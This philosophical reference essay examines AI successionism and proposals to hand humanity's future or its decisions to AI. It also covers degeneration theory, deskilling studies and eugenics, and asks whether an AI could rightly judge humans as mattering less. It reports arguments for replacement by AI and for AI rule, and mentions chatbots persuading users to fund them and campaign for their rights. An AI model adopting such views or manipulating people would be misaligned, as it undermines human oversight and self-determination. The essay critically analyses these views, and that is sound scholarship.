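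Another difficulty is how the theory treats individuals. At the best split under the square root, a unit of human welfare counts for as much as 1,000 units of super-beneficiary welfare. It would then be better to relieve one person's headache than 999 equally bad headaches among the digital minds. Hong accepts that a small benefit to a better-off individual can outweigh a large benefit to someone worse off, if the better-off individual belongs to a much more disadvantaged group. He thinks we must accept this to stop digital minds from crowding us out. But a digital mind in pain gains nothing from its group's enormous total welfare, so it could fairly ask why its headache matters less. Shulman and Bostrom warn that special treatment for humans might resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy.

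The polar bear example doesn't settle the matter, because people may prefer the reserve when they value variety or the species itself, and neither reason requires a bear's welfare to count for more than a person's. Hong sets these values aside because he wants to argue from welfare alone.

### Which humans, and how many

Group prioritarianism protects the human group, not each human. If the best split gives humans 0.1% of the resources that now support 8 billion people, that share could support about 8 million at present standards. Under the theory, losing the other 99.9% of people would be an improvement if super-beneficiaries already existed and could use their resources. Since Hong also assumes that people should always do what has the best results, his theory would seem to require the change even if it meant taking resources from people who needed them to live. Nozick could object to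 this almost as strongly as he objected to the utility monster. In a much richer universe, 0.1% might support everyone alive today and many more, but the theory doesn't guarantee that.

The theory also doesn't determine who the remaining humans would be. If w_h is total human welfare, the human share should go to whichever humans gain the most from it, and replacing one person with a happier one would be an improvement. The best use of that share might also be to support a huge number of people with lives barely worth living, as on the total view.

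It is also unclear who counts as human. If emulations of human brains count, and they gain more welfare from the same resources than biological humans do, the human share would do the most good if emulations used all of it. Humanity would then survive without any biological humans. Under Hong's test, emulations would probably count as a separate group because of their large advantage, but then someone who gave up their biological body to become an emulation would no longer belong to humanity.

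## The call to build a worthy successor

Shulman, Bostrom and Hong look for a future that humans share with better-off minds, but some people in and around the AI industry would let better minds replace humans entirely. The journalist Sigal Samuel met a roomful of them at "Worthy Successor", a New York symposium held in September 2025, and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026).

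Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who researches the AI market, organised the invitation-only event at the New York Academy of Sciences. Guests included staff from the AI developers Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that influence American AI policy. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued that AI could be just a tool that helps people flourish. Faggella called him brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

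Over drinks afterwards, a biologist said that AI should work out how to merge humans with machines and then control its own evolution. He expected only a select group of people to make it through. A researcher from a major AI company didn't mind if no humans survived, because AIs had been trained on human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on. Libraries also preserve human writing, but few people would find extinction much more acceptable because libraries survived. Samuel thinks such views are becoming highly influential. People from important institutions were interested enough in them to attend, though at least one guest, Carson, disagreed.

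Samuel calls these people AI successionists. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres objects that the label hides how many other people want posthumans to replace our species. These people reject succession by AI but want to become the posthumans themselves, for example by uploading their minds to computers. But if the point of survival is to conserve what exists now, an uploaded mind that no longer resembles a person may be no better than an AI.

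### Faggella's criteria

Faggella hosts a podcast, *The Trajectory*, on which about thirty guests have discussed what a worthy successor would be. He defines it as an intelligence so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer" it, rather than humanity, to determine the future path of life. He thinks creating one should be the moral aim of advanced AI, and contrasts this with AI that remains humanity's tool forever.

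This definition makes our preference the test, but people can prefer the wrong thing. A skilled manipulator might make us glad to hand over the future to it even if it weren't wise. So the definition also needs an account of what would make the preference a good one.

Faggella said in New York that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and compared it to a flame that humanity carries like a torch. AI might carry the flame much further, he said, and have blissful experiences that we could never dream of. If so, he asked, shouldn't we let it? A worthy successor would therefore have to be conscious and able to spread consciousness widely. He calls what should grow "potentia", roughly the whole range of powers that life could ever develop.

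This argument is about value, so it would still apply even if humans could easily stop AI from taking over. It gives us a reason to create conscious AIs, which could exist alongside humans. But it is a reason to end humanity only if humans are using something the AIs need. The universe is full of unused matter, so that might not be true for a very long time.

"Potentia" is also too vague to show what the best future would contain, and more exact goals of this sort have had very bad implications. Suppose we wanted to maximize complexity, and measured a thing's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. Random noise is more complex by this measure than any poem of the same length, so the best universe would be full of noise. Until someone says how to measure potentia, we can't tell whether it has a similar flaw.

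Samuel objects that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to us. Faggella could reply that an AI's bliss would be valuable to the AI. That is a good reason to care about conscious AIs, but it doesn't reduce the value people have to one another.

Faggella has also said that moral value will not always belong to creatures with opposable thumbs. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes the remark and criticizes successionists for calling humanity an expendable stepping stone while assuming that intelligent, conscious beings are important in the grand scheme of things. The two claims are consistent, because humans could matter while other beings mattered more. But if conscious beings matter, so do the humans alive now, and a case for replacing them has to explain what those humans are owed.

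### Cosmic duty and the charge of speciesism

The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts online as Beff Jezos, founded the effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement in 2022. He calls it a "meta-religion" based on faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems, and says the movement has no particular allegiance to biology.

Verdon draws on a theory in physics about how life began. According to the theory, matter under a steady flow of energy tends to arrange itself so that it captures more energy, which helps it persist and copy itself. He infers that futures are exponentially more likely if matter in them has captured more free energy (energy that can do work) and turned more of it into entropy. E/acc aims to speed up this process.

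Even if the physics is right, it shows only which futures are likely. We would still need a reason to think that capturing energy is good. A forest fire turns far more free energy into entropy than a novelist does in a lifetime, and nobody thinks the fire is the greater achievement. It is also unclear why anyone should help bring about a future that is already so likely. Our help makes little difference if that future will happen anyway, and if it won't, we still need a reason to bring it about.

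Google co-founder Larry Page made a different argument at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015. He called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life, and Musk replied that he was indeed pro-human. Tegmark, quoted by Futurism, remembers Page calling digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. The charge of speciesism concerns only whether that step is desirable, which is a question of value and separate from whether it is natural.

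The charge would be fair if Musk gave less weight to a digital mind's pain merely because it wasn't human. It is less convincing against someone who just doesn't want humans to lose their place. To show why, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) that scientists detect a huge alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams. Alexander asks whether we should stop them if we could do it with a clever trick, and bets that even Page would side with the humans. He adds that it would be very strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out.

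He explains this by appealing to rights to life, liberty and property, which he thinks matter more than who is superior. He would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if it happened without force. Many successionists can agree with him, and both Shiller and Richard Sutton rule out force. The alien fleet example is therefore an objection to conquest, but not to a future in which people freely choose to have fewer children and leave the Earth to machines.

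### Sutton on inevitability

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in his field. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons to think that AIs, or humans augmented by AI, will inevitably succeed us:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
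3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

The last step is open to doubt, since the most intelligent people rarely run countries, though the gap in intelligence between species may matter more than gaps between people. Patel accepted all four steps but pointed out that succession could still take many forms, and Sutton agreed that some would be good and others bad. So even if all four steps are true, they don't settle whether any form of succession would be better than humans staying in charge.

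Even if AI is inevitable, that is no reason to welcome it, though Sutton sometimes writes as if it were. In the summary of his talk *The future of AI*, he says that we can see AI as an unavoidable stage in the history of the universe, and that if we do, we should welcome it with courage and pride. Everyone alive today will die, but that is no reason to welcome a murderer. Accepting what we can't change may give us peace of mind, but it doesn't make the outcome good.

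He also argued to Patel that building intelligence would be a great success for science and the humanities, because people have tried for thousands of years to understand how they think. He then asked listeners to take "the point of view of the universe". In his history, dust forms stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life now creates things by design. Humans can have children without understanding how intelligence works, but he expects us to understand the minds we design and be able to change them.

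A later stage is not necessarily a better one. If physicists are right, the stars will eventually burn out, and that will also be a later stage. Patel also doubted that we fully understand the AIs we are creating. If we don't, they resemble children more than designs in the respect Sutton thinks important.

Sutton compares AIs to children. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a Wall Street Journal essay in which he asks whether a parent would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. When asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he began by saying there is nothing sacred about human DNA. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he also argued it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves.

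If AIs have moral status, Sutton is right that we could wrong them by controlling them. But most societies restrain adults who threaten to kill people, without denying that those adults have rights. Killing humans could be wrong because they want to live, even if nothing about their DNA is sacred.

Sutton thinks humanity has a poor record, so he is open to change, and he dislikes the entitlement in saying that we were here first. Patel answered that people in Russia before the revolution also had good reason to want change, but should have asked what kind. He added that we would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis even though they would be human. He suggested giving AIs sound values, as parents try to do with their children. Sutton asked whether any values are universal, and Patel said probably not, but that parents still teach honesty. By the end, Sutton was saying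 that change should be voluntary. This would limit succession, but his four steps do nothing to ensure that anyone will respect the limit.

### Hanson on descendants

Sutton told Patel that we can choose whether to celebrate AIs as our offspring or to be horrified by them. Robin Hanson thinks whether they are our offspring is a matter of fact, and argues in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* (2026) that future AIs are literally our descendants. Evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals that exist alongside them, even similar ones, and to indulge their descendants, even very different ones. So Hanson thinks we are wrong to treat future AIs as rivals.

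Hanson takes his definition of descendants from the general theory of Darwinian selection. Roughly, your descendants are later things that resemble you because of what you did, and that tend to produce similar things in turn. DNA is only one way to pass on a resemblance. People also pass on behaviour through culture, which he says has driven most human evolution for hundreds of thousands of years. On this definition, a novel is its author's descendant, and so are the writers it influences. Even a pebble counts if you kick another pebble into it, though that lineage soon ends.

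Hanson thinks we should be selective about which descendants we indulge, favoring those that inherit more of our features, most need our support, do the least harm to our other descendants, and seem likely to spread widely whatever happens. He thinks advanced AIs will do well by these standards because they are inheriting nearly everything in our culture that they can.

One reader replied that Hanson had not explained why we should care about descendants in this sense. Instinct and tradition have taught people to care about their biological descendants, and calling AIs descendants doesn't extend that concern to them. The reply seems right, because if a pebble can be a descendant, being one is not enough to matter. Hanson's four standards must then determine which descendants matter, and they don't clearly favour AIs. Suppose a programmer has a daughter and also helps to build an AI. The daughter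 inherits her mother's genes and much of her culture, while the AI inherits only culture, mostly from strangers. If the AI takes resources the daughter needs, it also harms another descendant.

An AI can be both a descendant and a rival, since everyone alive when it is switched on has to share a world with it. Hanson's argument, like e/acc's, starts from what evolution tends to produce, so the claim that we ought to indulge such descendants needs separate support.

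### Which traits a successor would need

Alexander would be fairly happy with some successors. In his optimistic story, robots and cyborgs set off across the galaxy and remember us fondly. They have art, political quarrels and monuments to great robots of the past, and we would understand their art about as well as a caveman would understand *Ulysses*. In his pessimistic story, an unconscious AI turns the galaxy into paperclips and erases all record of us. He expects something in between, and how bad that would be depends on the successors' traits.

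He puts consciousness first, because a universe that lost it forever might have lost everything of value. He would also want the AIs to be distinct individuals, since millions of copies of one program might behave more like a hive mind than a nation. And he hopes they would care about art, science and philosophy. Any capable AI would study physics because it would help the AI achieve its goals. But music may be an accidental by-product of how the human brain works, and an AI built for one purpose might have no use for it.

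Some people, like the biologist in New York, hope to avoid the problem by merging with AI. Alexander doubts that this would keep humans important for long. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs alone, but now the human adds nothing. A person merged with an AI might similarly become a slightly worse version of the AI.

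Faggella could accept nearly all of this, since he wants a worthy successor, not just any successor. Someone less attached to human culture might answer that demanding music is parochial, and that a successor could have better pleasures of its own. Alexander's story already allows for strange art, so he doesn't have to insist on music. His main disagreement with the more relaxed successionists is that he doesn't expect AIs with the right traits to appear by default. If he is right, even people who want a successor have reason to slow down until they know how to build a good one.

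### Preferring one's own kind

Nina Panickssery, who often argues against successionism, opposes it because she prefers her own kind, and does not rely on any special trait of humans. In *Why I am not a successionist*, she says that biology has given her this preference, and agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans. She also prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits, and would never have her relatives killed or sterilised to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people.

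Successionists respond to the preference for humans in several ways. Page calls it prejudice. People have also strongly preferred their own race, and the strength of that preference did not justify it. Hanson says that AIs belong to the human family. Others may say that they don't share the preference, and feel no closer to humans living 10,000 years from now than to AIs living then.

The family example is more convincing about the present than about whether humans should exist in 10,000 years. Most of us would refuse to have our relatives killed or sterilised for the sake of better people, but we may refuse out of respect for them as individuals, which would apply equally to a friend who happened to be an AI. To argue that humans should exist in the distant future, Panickssery needs the further claim that people are entitled to care about their own kind as a whole. Bernard Williams defended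 a similar partiality, discussed below.

Even so, her argument shifts some of the burden of proof onto successionists, who often ask what objective feature makes humans worth keeping. A parent can refuse to exchange a daughter without first answering that question about her, and perhaps humans don't have to answer it about humanity either.

### Why the idea might spread anyway

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, AI risk researcher Jan Kulveit asks why people come to believe in succession. He argues that the idea could spread whether or not it is true, because it relieves a painful tension. Many people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could destroy humanity, but they also want to see themselves as good. They may be sad that machines will outdo them, afraid of ending up on the wrong side of history, and used to thinking of technology as progress. Believing that replacing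 humanity is a noble achievement removes all of these worries and lets them see themselves as heroes.

Kulveit thinks the ideas that could support such a belief are already common. Some people dwell on human cruelty, which makes losing humanity seem less sad. Others extend the fight against racism to machines, or describe AIs as our children. A third group treats the outcome as inevitable. For example, he quotes three writers who claim our only real choice is whether to hasten the revolution ourselves or wait for others to start it.

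Successionists can answer that the origin of a belief doesn't show whether it is true. One commenter, who thought it bad form to psychologise opponents before answering them, said that someone could write much the same essay about AI safety. Fear of disaster also spreads easily and lets people cast themselves as heroes. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat similar concerns about how ideas of AI doom spread. His analysis still has some force, because if people in AI companies would find succession attractive even if it were wrong, the number of them who accept it is weak evidence that it is right. But we still have to judge Faggella's and Shiller's arguments on their merits.

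Kulveit also accuses successionists of defending a modest claim, that some form of succession might one day be desirable, and then acting as if they had shown that the forms we are likely to get are good. He warns against mistaking persuasion for moral insight. Chatbots have already persuaded some users to give them money and campaign for their rights, though they have made little progress in philosophy. This is a serious problem for Faggella's test, which depends on what we would gladly prefer.

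He also objects that succession would be illegitimate. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so he thinks succession would in practice require force or trickery. He also denies that people alive today have the right to choose extinction on behalf of everyone who might come later. A successionist could answer that people might change their minds freely, and that keeping the future human also makes a choice for later generations. But keeping humanity going lets those generations decide to make way for machines later, while extinction could be reversed only by the machines, if at all.

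### Carlsmith's wiser civilisation

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a position between Faggella's and Panickssery's. He appeared on *The Trajectory* in a personal capacity while working as an adviser at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy. According to Faggella's summary of *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, Carlsmith thinks the successor should be a wiser civilisation rather than a single entity. AI would help people think more clearly, do better philosophy and be truer to what is good.

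This view doesn't require humanity to stay as it is forever. Kulveit similarly suggests that a much wiser humanity might eventually decide to hand over to a successor, which would be very different from being pushed aside by competition. Neither view requires knowing now what the best successor would be.

A successionist might complain that the delay would waste good lives, but if civilisation could last a billion years, spending a thousand of them on the decision would use only a millionth of the time. Sutton's concern about slavery is harder to answer. If the AIs that help us reflect are conscious, they may have interests of their own during those thousand years, and it would be wrong to treat them merely as tools. Carlsmith's approach would then need to include them in the civilisation that does the reflecting.

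### Handing over decisions

Humanity could lose control to AI without being replaced, if people lived long and happy lives under an AI government they had no power to remove. It could also be replaced without ever losing control, if people governed themselves until the last generation died and left everything to machines. Faggella's definition of a worthy successor is about who determines the future, so strictly speaking, it could allow humans to survive. Samuel describes successionists as willing to hand over the world even if humans go extinct.

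Some people accept the loss of control because they fear extinction more. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) recalls someone at a large AI company who expected a superintelligent AI to rule humanity permanently. He didn't want this, but he saw no other option once such an AI existed, and he preferred it to everyone dying. Teslo found that many people in San Francisco consider rule by a benevolent AI one of the better outcomes. She objects that even the hopeful visions leave little room for human self-determination. The man's view again rests on inevitability, and it gives no reason to favour AI rule if people could avoid both that and extinction.

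In November 2026 the question became a public dispute among AI leaders. On the 19th, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) criticised effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good, for being too open to handing the future to AI. Six days later, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Newsweek reported that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will. He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes,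 and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is clear for a single task, such as driving a car, but less clear for many tasks together. Suppose a country lets AI set its interest rates, assign its hospital beds, decide who gets bail and draft its laws. Voters might have good reason to delegate each task, but together these tasks make up much of what a government does. Whether AI then governs the country depends largely on whether voters can still understand and reverse its decisions.

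## When humans would count as degenerate: the sea squirt and the Eloi

People who hand more and more of their decisions to machines might lose the ability to make them. Victorian biologists called this kind of decline degeneration. In *Degeneration* (1880), the British zoologist E. Ray Lankester argued that natural selection can leave a species as it is, make its structure more complex, or make its structure simpler. He defined degeneration, the third outcome, as a gradual change by which an organism becomes "adapted to less varied and less complex conditions of life".

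Lankester's main example was the sea squirt, a leathery bag with two openings that sits on a rock and filters water. The young of some species look like tadpoles and can swim. They have a rod like a primitive backbone, a throat with gill slits, a nerve cord with a brain, and an eye inside the brain. Lankester noted that the only other animals with all four features are vertebrates. The young sea squirt then fixes its head to a stone. Its tail wastes away, its eye disappears and its brain stays very small. Lankester concluded that sea squirts descend from much more elaborate animals.

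Biologists no longer class sea squirts as vertebrates, but still count them among our closest invertebrate relatives. They have also abandoned the law Lankester relied on, that a growing animal repeats the stages of its ancestry, so the larva is weaker evidence about the ancestor than he thought.

An animal can lose a part without degenerating in Lankester's sense. Some lizards have lost their front legs but are otherwise much like their relatives, and he counted this as only a local loss. He judged the whole animal by whether it dealt with its surroundings in simpler ways than its ancestors did. He thought the usual cause of degeneration was an easy life. Once food and safety come without effort, the organs that helped to get them shrink, and he compared this to what happens to a healthy man who suddenly inherits a fortune.

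The definition doesn't imply that a degenerate animal does badly. Natural selection produced the adult sea squirt, and an eye would be of little use to something that never moves. The sea squirt has declined only in complexity.

Lankester was much less careful when he applied the idea to people. He claimed that Aboriginal Australians and the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, among others, descended from more cultivated ancestors. He had no good evidence for this, and people who find food and shelter in a desert do not live in simple conditions. He also warned Europeans that they might be turning into "intellectual Barnacles", content with comfort and superstition. His evidence was that their sense of beauty had not improved since the ancient Greeks built the Parthenon, which would show stagnation rather than decline.

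### The Eloi

H. G. Wells mocked the belief that evolution always leads upwards, calling it "excelsior biology" in an 1891 essay, according to Birkbeck's *Biographical Essay*. *Man of the Year Million* credits his 1895 novel *The Time Machine* with bringing Lankester's ideas to readers who had never met them in scientific form.

In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, an inventor travels to the year 802,701 and meets the Eloi, small and gentle descendants of humanity who live on fruit among ruined palaces. They tire easily and soon lose interest in new things. In *The Countdown to Extinction*, McLean reads the novel as a deliberate reversal of the philosopher Herbert Spencer's proposed law that everything from solar systems to languages develops from the simple to the complex. The Eloi have no separate occupations and no writing, and their language consists almost entirely of verbs and concrete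 nouns. When one of them, Weena, is drowning, none of the others tries to save her.

At first the traveller supposes that people overcame danger, disease and want so completely that strength and cleverness were no longer useful. This is Lankester's explanation applied to humans. Then he discovers the Morlocks, pale creatures who tend machines underground and come up at night to hunt the Eloi for food. He guesses that the Eloi descend from a ruling class and the Morlocks from its workers, and that the Morlocks kept more initiative because machines still require some thought. McLean points out that the Morlocks are also simpler than their ancestors, but they still cooperate and make the Eloi's sandals, the only complex things the traveller finds anyone making.

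When he realises that the Eloi are livestock, the traveller tries not to care. He tells himself that they are no longer intelligent enough to be tormented by their situation, and that humanity brought it on itself through selfishness. He can't keep this up, because they still seem too human. They can also still suffer, as Weena's terror of the dark shows. If the Eloi felt no fear or pain, the traveller might have less reason to pity them, but that would be because they couldn't suffer, not because they had degenerated so far.

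### The Machine and petty pursuits

In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), humanity's decline is partly deliberate. People live underground in identical rooms, and a worldwide Machine supplies their food, air and conversation. Officials examine every infant at birth and destroy those likely to grow up strong, reasoning that an athlete would be miserable in such a life. One man, Kuno, exercises until he can climb to the surface without a permit. The authorities have already refused to let him become a father, and now they threaten him with death by exposure. His mother sees the hair on his lip and thinks he is reverting to a savage type.

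Kuno, the one man who can still climb a ladder, is degenerate by his mother's standard, while by his own standard everyone else is, because they have lost their sense of space and touch. Lankester's definition supports Kuno, because life in a single room is less varied than life outdoors. But his mother spends her days lecturing and exchanging ideas, and she could say this is a higher kind of life.

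Her position is also weaker because nobody understands more than a small part of the Machine. When the music develops a fault and the fruit goes mouldy, people complain and then get used to it. Eventually the whole system fails and the people in it die. This suggests measuring decline by whether people could cope if their circumstances changed, a test that doesn't depend much on taste. But most people in modern cities would fail it, since they couldn't feed themselves if the shops closed.

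The Machine serves people however far they decline, until it fails. Özkural worried that an AI devoted to human happiness would do the same, serving petty pursuits. He doubted that even an AI acting on an idealised version of people's wishes would send us to other star systems, and thought it might provide luxury homes and sports cars instead. He also wondered whether people might one day feel they had had enough and order the AI to dismantle itself.

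Özkural's examples don't show degeneration. People already want luxury homes and sports cars, and a society that had always wanted them would trouble him just as much, although it hadn't declined. His real complaint is that people want the wrong things. He may be right, but an AI that overruled people's petty wishes would need some way to tell them from wishes it simply didn't share.

### What the judgement requires

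The following conditions are this reference's own analysis. To call humans degenerate, someone needs to establish four things:

- A scale, meaning the ability or quality in which people have declined.
- A baseline, meaning the earlier or proper state from which they have declined.
- A real decline, so that people do worse than they did before. A chess player who is as strong as ever has not declined just because a program can now beat her.
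- Persistence, so that the loss would remain if circumstances changed. A pianist who hasn't practised for a month is only rusty.

This doesn't establish how anyone should treat them. We need a further premise to conclude from their decline that they matter less.

| Case | Scale | Baseline | Real decline? | Persistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea squirt | Complexity of body and senses | A free-swimming ancestor | Yes, if Lankester was right about the ancestor | Yes, every generation repeats the loss |
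| Eloi | Intelligence, strength and language | Humans of Wells's time | Yes | Yes, over many generations |
| People in the Machine | Strength and understanding of what keeps them alive | People who built the Machine | Yes | Mostly, though Kuno recovers some strength by exercising |

The Eloi are the clearest case of human degeneration, because Wells invented them to illustrate it. Their decline does not by itself make them matter less than their ancestors did. Suppose another people, the Iloe, had exactly the same minds, feelings and lives as the Eloi but were descended from lemurs. It would be very strange to save an Iloe before an Eloi because the Iloe had risen and the Eloi had declined. If either group matters less than we do, it must be because of what its members are like now. The next section considers whether moral status depends on abilities in that way.

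Decline can also matter because it is usually a loss, which gives us a reason to prevent it or to help those who have suffered it, as we help someone recover from a stroke. Someone who can no longer judge what is safe may also need more protection than before. These are reasons to do more for people who have declined, and Lankester drew a similar conclusion when he urged his readers to avoid degeneration by studying science.

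### Are people losing abilities now?

The economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) analysed the scores of more than 730,000 Norwegian men, born between 1962 and 1991, on intelligence tests taken for military service. Average scores rose among men born up to about 1975 and fell among those born later. Press reports put the fall at around seven IQ points per generation.

Bratsberg and Rogeberg then compared brothers and found that both the rise and the fall in scores appeared within families, and were large enough to account for the whole national trend. Less able parents having more children, or immigration changing the population, would not explain why younger brothers scored lower than older ones. The cause therefore seems to be something that changed as the men grew up, such as schooling or how they spent their time, and not their genes.

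Later work makes it less certain that ability fell at all. Wahlkrantz and Melin (2026), in *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, reviewed 33 papers on such tests and urged caution in drawing conclusions from them. Norway's test has stayed largely the same since 1954, but the arithmetic part became multiple choice in the 1990s. Men born in 1975 turned 18 in 1993, so the format changed at roughly the time scores began to fall. Comparing brothers can't rule out the format change as the cause, because a younger brother might have taken a different version. Wahlkrantz and Melin also report that the pattern-matching part measures high scorers poorly.

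Norway is not alone. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* mentions a review that found falling scores in seven European countries, but also notes that scores rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century. Seven decades at that rate would add about 21 points, three times the reported loss per generation. So Norwegian men may score lower than their fathers did and still score well above their great-grandfathers. This comparison is of scores, not intelligence in general. *Wait, Where’s the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* cites a warning that a generation with higher scores isn't necessarily smarter in practice, and the same caution should apply to lower scores.

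The other study concerns a single skill, finding adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help with this. They counted only colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients.

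A drop of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients. But the study didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for. It also didn't test whether the doctors' skill would return after some time without AI.

Both studies have a clear scale and baseline. The decline is probably real in Poland and less certain in Norway, and neither study shows that it would persist. If changes in how people grew up lowered the Norwegian scores, other changes might raise them again, and the Polish doctors might recover their skill with practice. These results are far from showing that humanity has degenerated. Even if they did, a doctor who misses more adenomas than she used to has a good reason to retrain and the same right to live as before.

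### How "declined" came to mean "matters less"

For several decades, many educated people treated decline as a reason to value some lives less. The French psychiatrist Bénédict Morel made degeneration a medical theory in 1857. He defined it as a diseased departure from an original human type, which he, as a Catholic, took to be humanity as God created it. He thought drink, bad air or poor soil could damage parents, and that their descendants inherited the damage in worse forms. One generation might be nervous, the next epileptic and the third insane, until the family ended in idiocy and sterility.

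In the 1890s, the critic Max Nordau extended the diagnosis to modern art in a book also called *Degeneration*. He found symptoms in Wagner, Ibsen, Tolstoy and Nietzsche, and predicted that degenerates would die out because they could not adapt to modern life. The Nazis later called art they confiscated "degenerate", though Nordau was Jewish and a leading Zionist.

In *The Theory of Good and Evil* (1907), the Oxford philosopher Hastings Rashdall held, without relying on the idea of decline, that a little of a higher kind of well-being can outweigh a lot of a lower kind. Mill had said much the same of pleasures. Rashdall's example was that the well-being, and perhaps the existence, of countless Chinese and Black people would have to be sacrificed so that "a higher life may be possible for a much smaller number of white men". He thought that probably nobody would hesitate over this. His reasoning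 has the same form as the perfectionist argument for sacrificing people with little potential for the sake of those with a great deal.

Eugenicists, who wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children, put such rankings into law. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in *Buck v. Bell*, by eight votes to one. The case concerned Carrie Buck, a young woman whose foster parents had her committed to a state institution as feeble-minded after she became pregnant. She later said that their nephew had raped her. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that it was better to stop the "manifestly unfit" from having children than to wait "to execute degenerate offspring for crime". American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws.

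Much of the science was false. Children don't inherit their parents' drinking as a steadily worsening disease. "Feeble-mindedness" was not a single inherited condition, and officials often applied the label to women who were simply poor or had children outside marriage. A social worker testified that Buck's baby daughter seemed not quite normal, but the girl later made her school's honour roll. Test scores also rose for most of the century, instead of showing the general decline that people had feared.

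Sterilisation would also have worked very slowly even on the eugenicists' own assumptions. Some of them thought that feeble-mindedness came from a recessive gene, so that only people with two copies had the condition. Suppose that a fraction q of all copies of the gene are the harmful version. With random mating, the condition affects q² of the population. If nobody with the condition has children, then after n generations the fraction is

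q_n = q/(1 + nq)

If 1 person in 100 has the condition, the gene's frequency, q, is 0.1. Reducing the condition to 1 person in 10,000 means reducing q to 0.01, which takes 90 generations, or more than 2,000 years. Progress is slow because most copies of the gene are in healthy carriers, whom nobody would sterilise.

Even if the science had been right, and Buck had a severe disability that her children would inherit, sterilising her by force would still have been wrong, because she had as much claim as anyone to decide what happened to her body. Holmes argued that since the state may ask its best citizens to die in war, it may ask lesser sacrifices of those who "sap the strength of the State". The comparison fails because conscription makes soldiers risk their lives to meet a common danger without assuming that their interests count for less than other people's, whereas Holmes singled people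 out because he thought less of them.

Rashdall made a similar mistake. His ranking of peoples was racist and false, but even if some group did enjoy higher pleasures or achieve more, it wouldn't follow that others should die to make room for it. Correcting the facts is therefore not enough, because someone could make the same inference from better facts.

### By whose standard an AI would judge

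An AI might get the facts right where the eugenicists got them wrong. Suppose it correctly reported that humans had declined on some important scale, then claimed that they therefore mattered less. Whether we should believe the moral claim depends on what makes moral judgements true and whether intelligence helps anyone make them well.

Moral realists hold that some moral judgements are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, a very intelligent AI might notice moral truths that we have missed. It might also be mistaken, and its mistakes would be hard to detect, because we can't check the claim that one kind of being matters less than another the way we check an astronomer's predictions by looking at the sky. Holmes was among the most admired judges of his time, and seven colleagues agreed with him. So it would be reasonable to ask the AI for its argument, and to be suspicious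 if the only argument was that humans had declined.

Some philosophers expect intelligent minds to converge on the same ethics if they know enough and reason well. Parfit hoped this was true of people under ideal conditions. If minds with completely separate origins all reached the same moral conclusion, that would be strong evidence for it. Agreement among current chatbots is much weaker evidence. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that large language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, because they learn from text that people wrote. If several models produce the claim that humans matter, or that degenerate people matter less, they may only be reproducing what people wrote.

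Relativists hold that a moral judgement is true only relative to some standard, and that no standard is correct for everyone. On this view, Kuno is defective by the Committee's standard and healthy by his own, and there is no further fact about which he really is. An AI's low opinion of humans would then have no special authority, however intelligent the AI was. But we could call its standard mistaken only by our own. If the AI were also much more powerful than us, it would act on its standard, and ours being equally good would not help us much.

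Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a mind with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal. A moral realist can accept this, since Özkural's torturing AI could know that torture is wrong and torture anyway. If the thesis is true, an AI's intelligence gives us no reason to trust its values. An AI with the goal of making everything as complex as possible might judge humans degenerate, as Lankester judged sea squirts, but its verdict would only reflect that goal.

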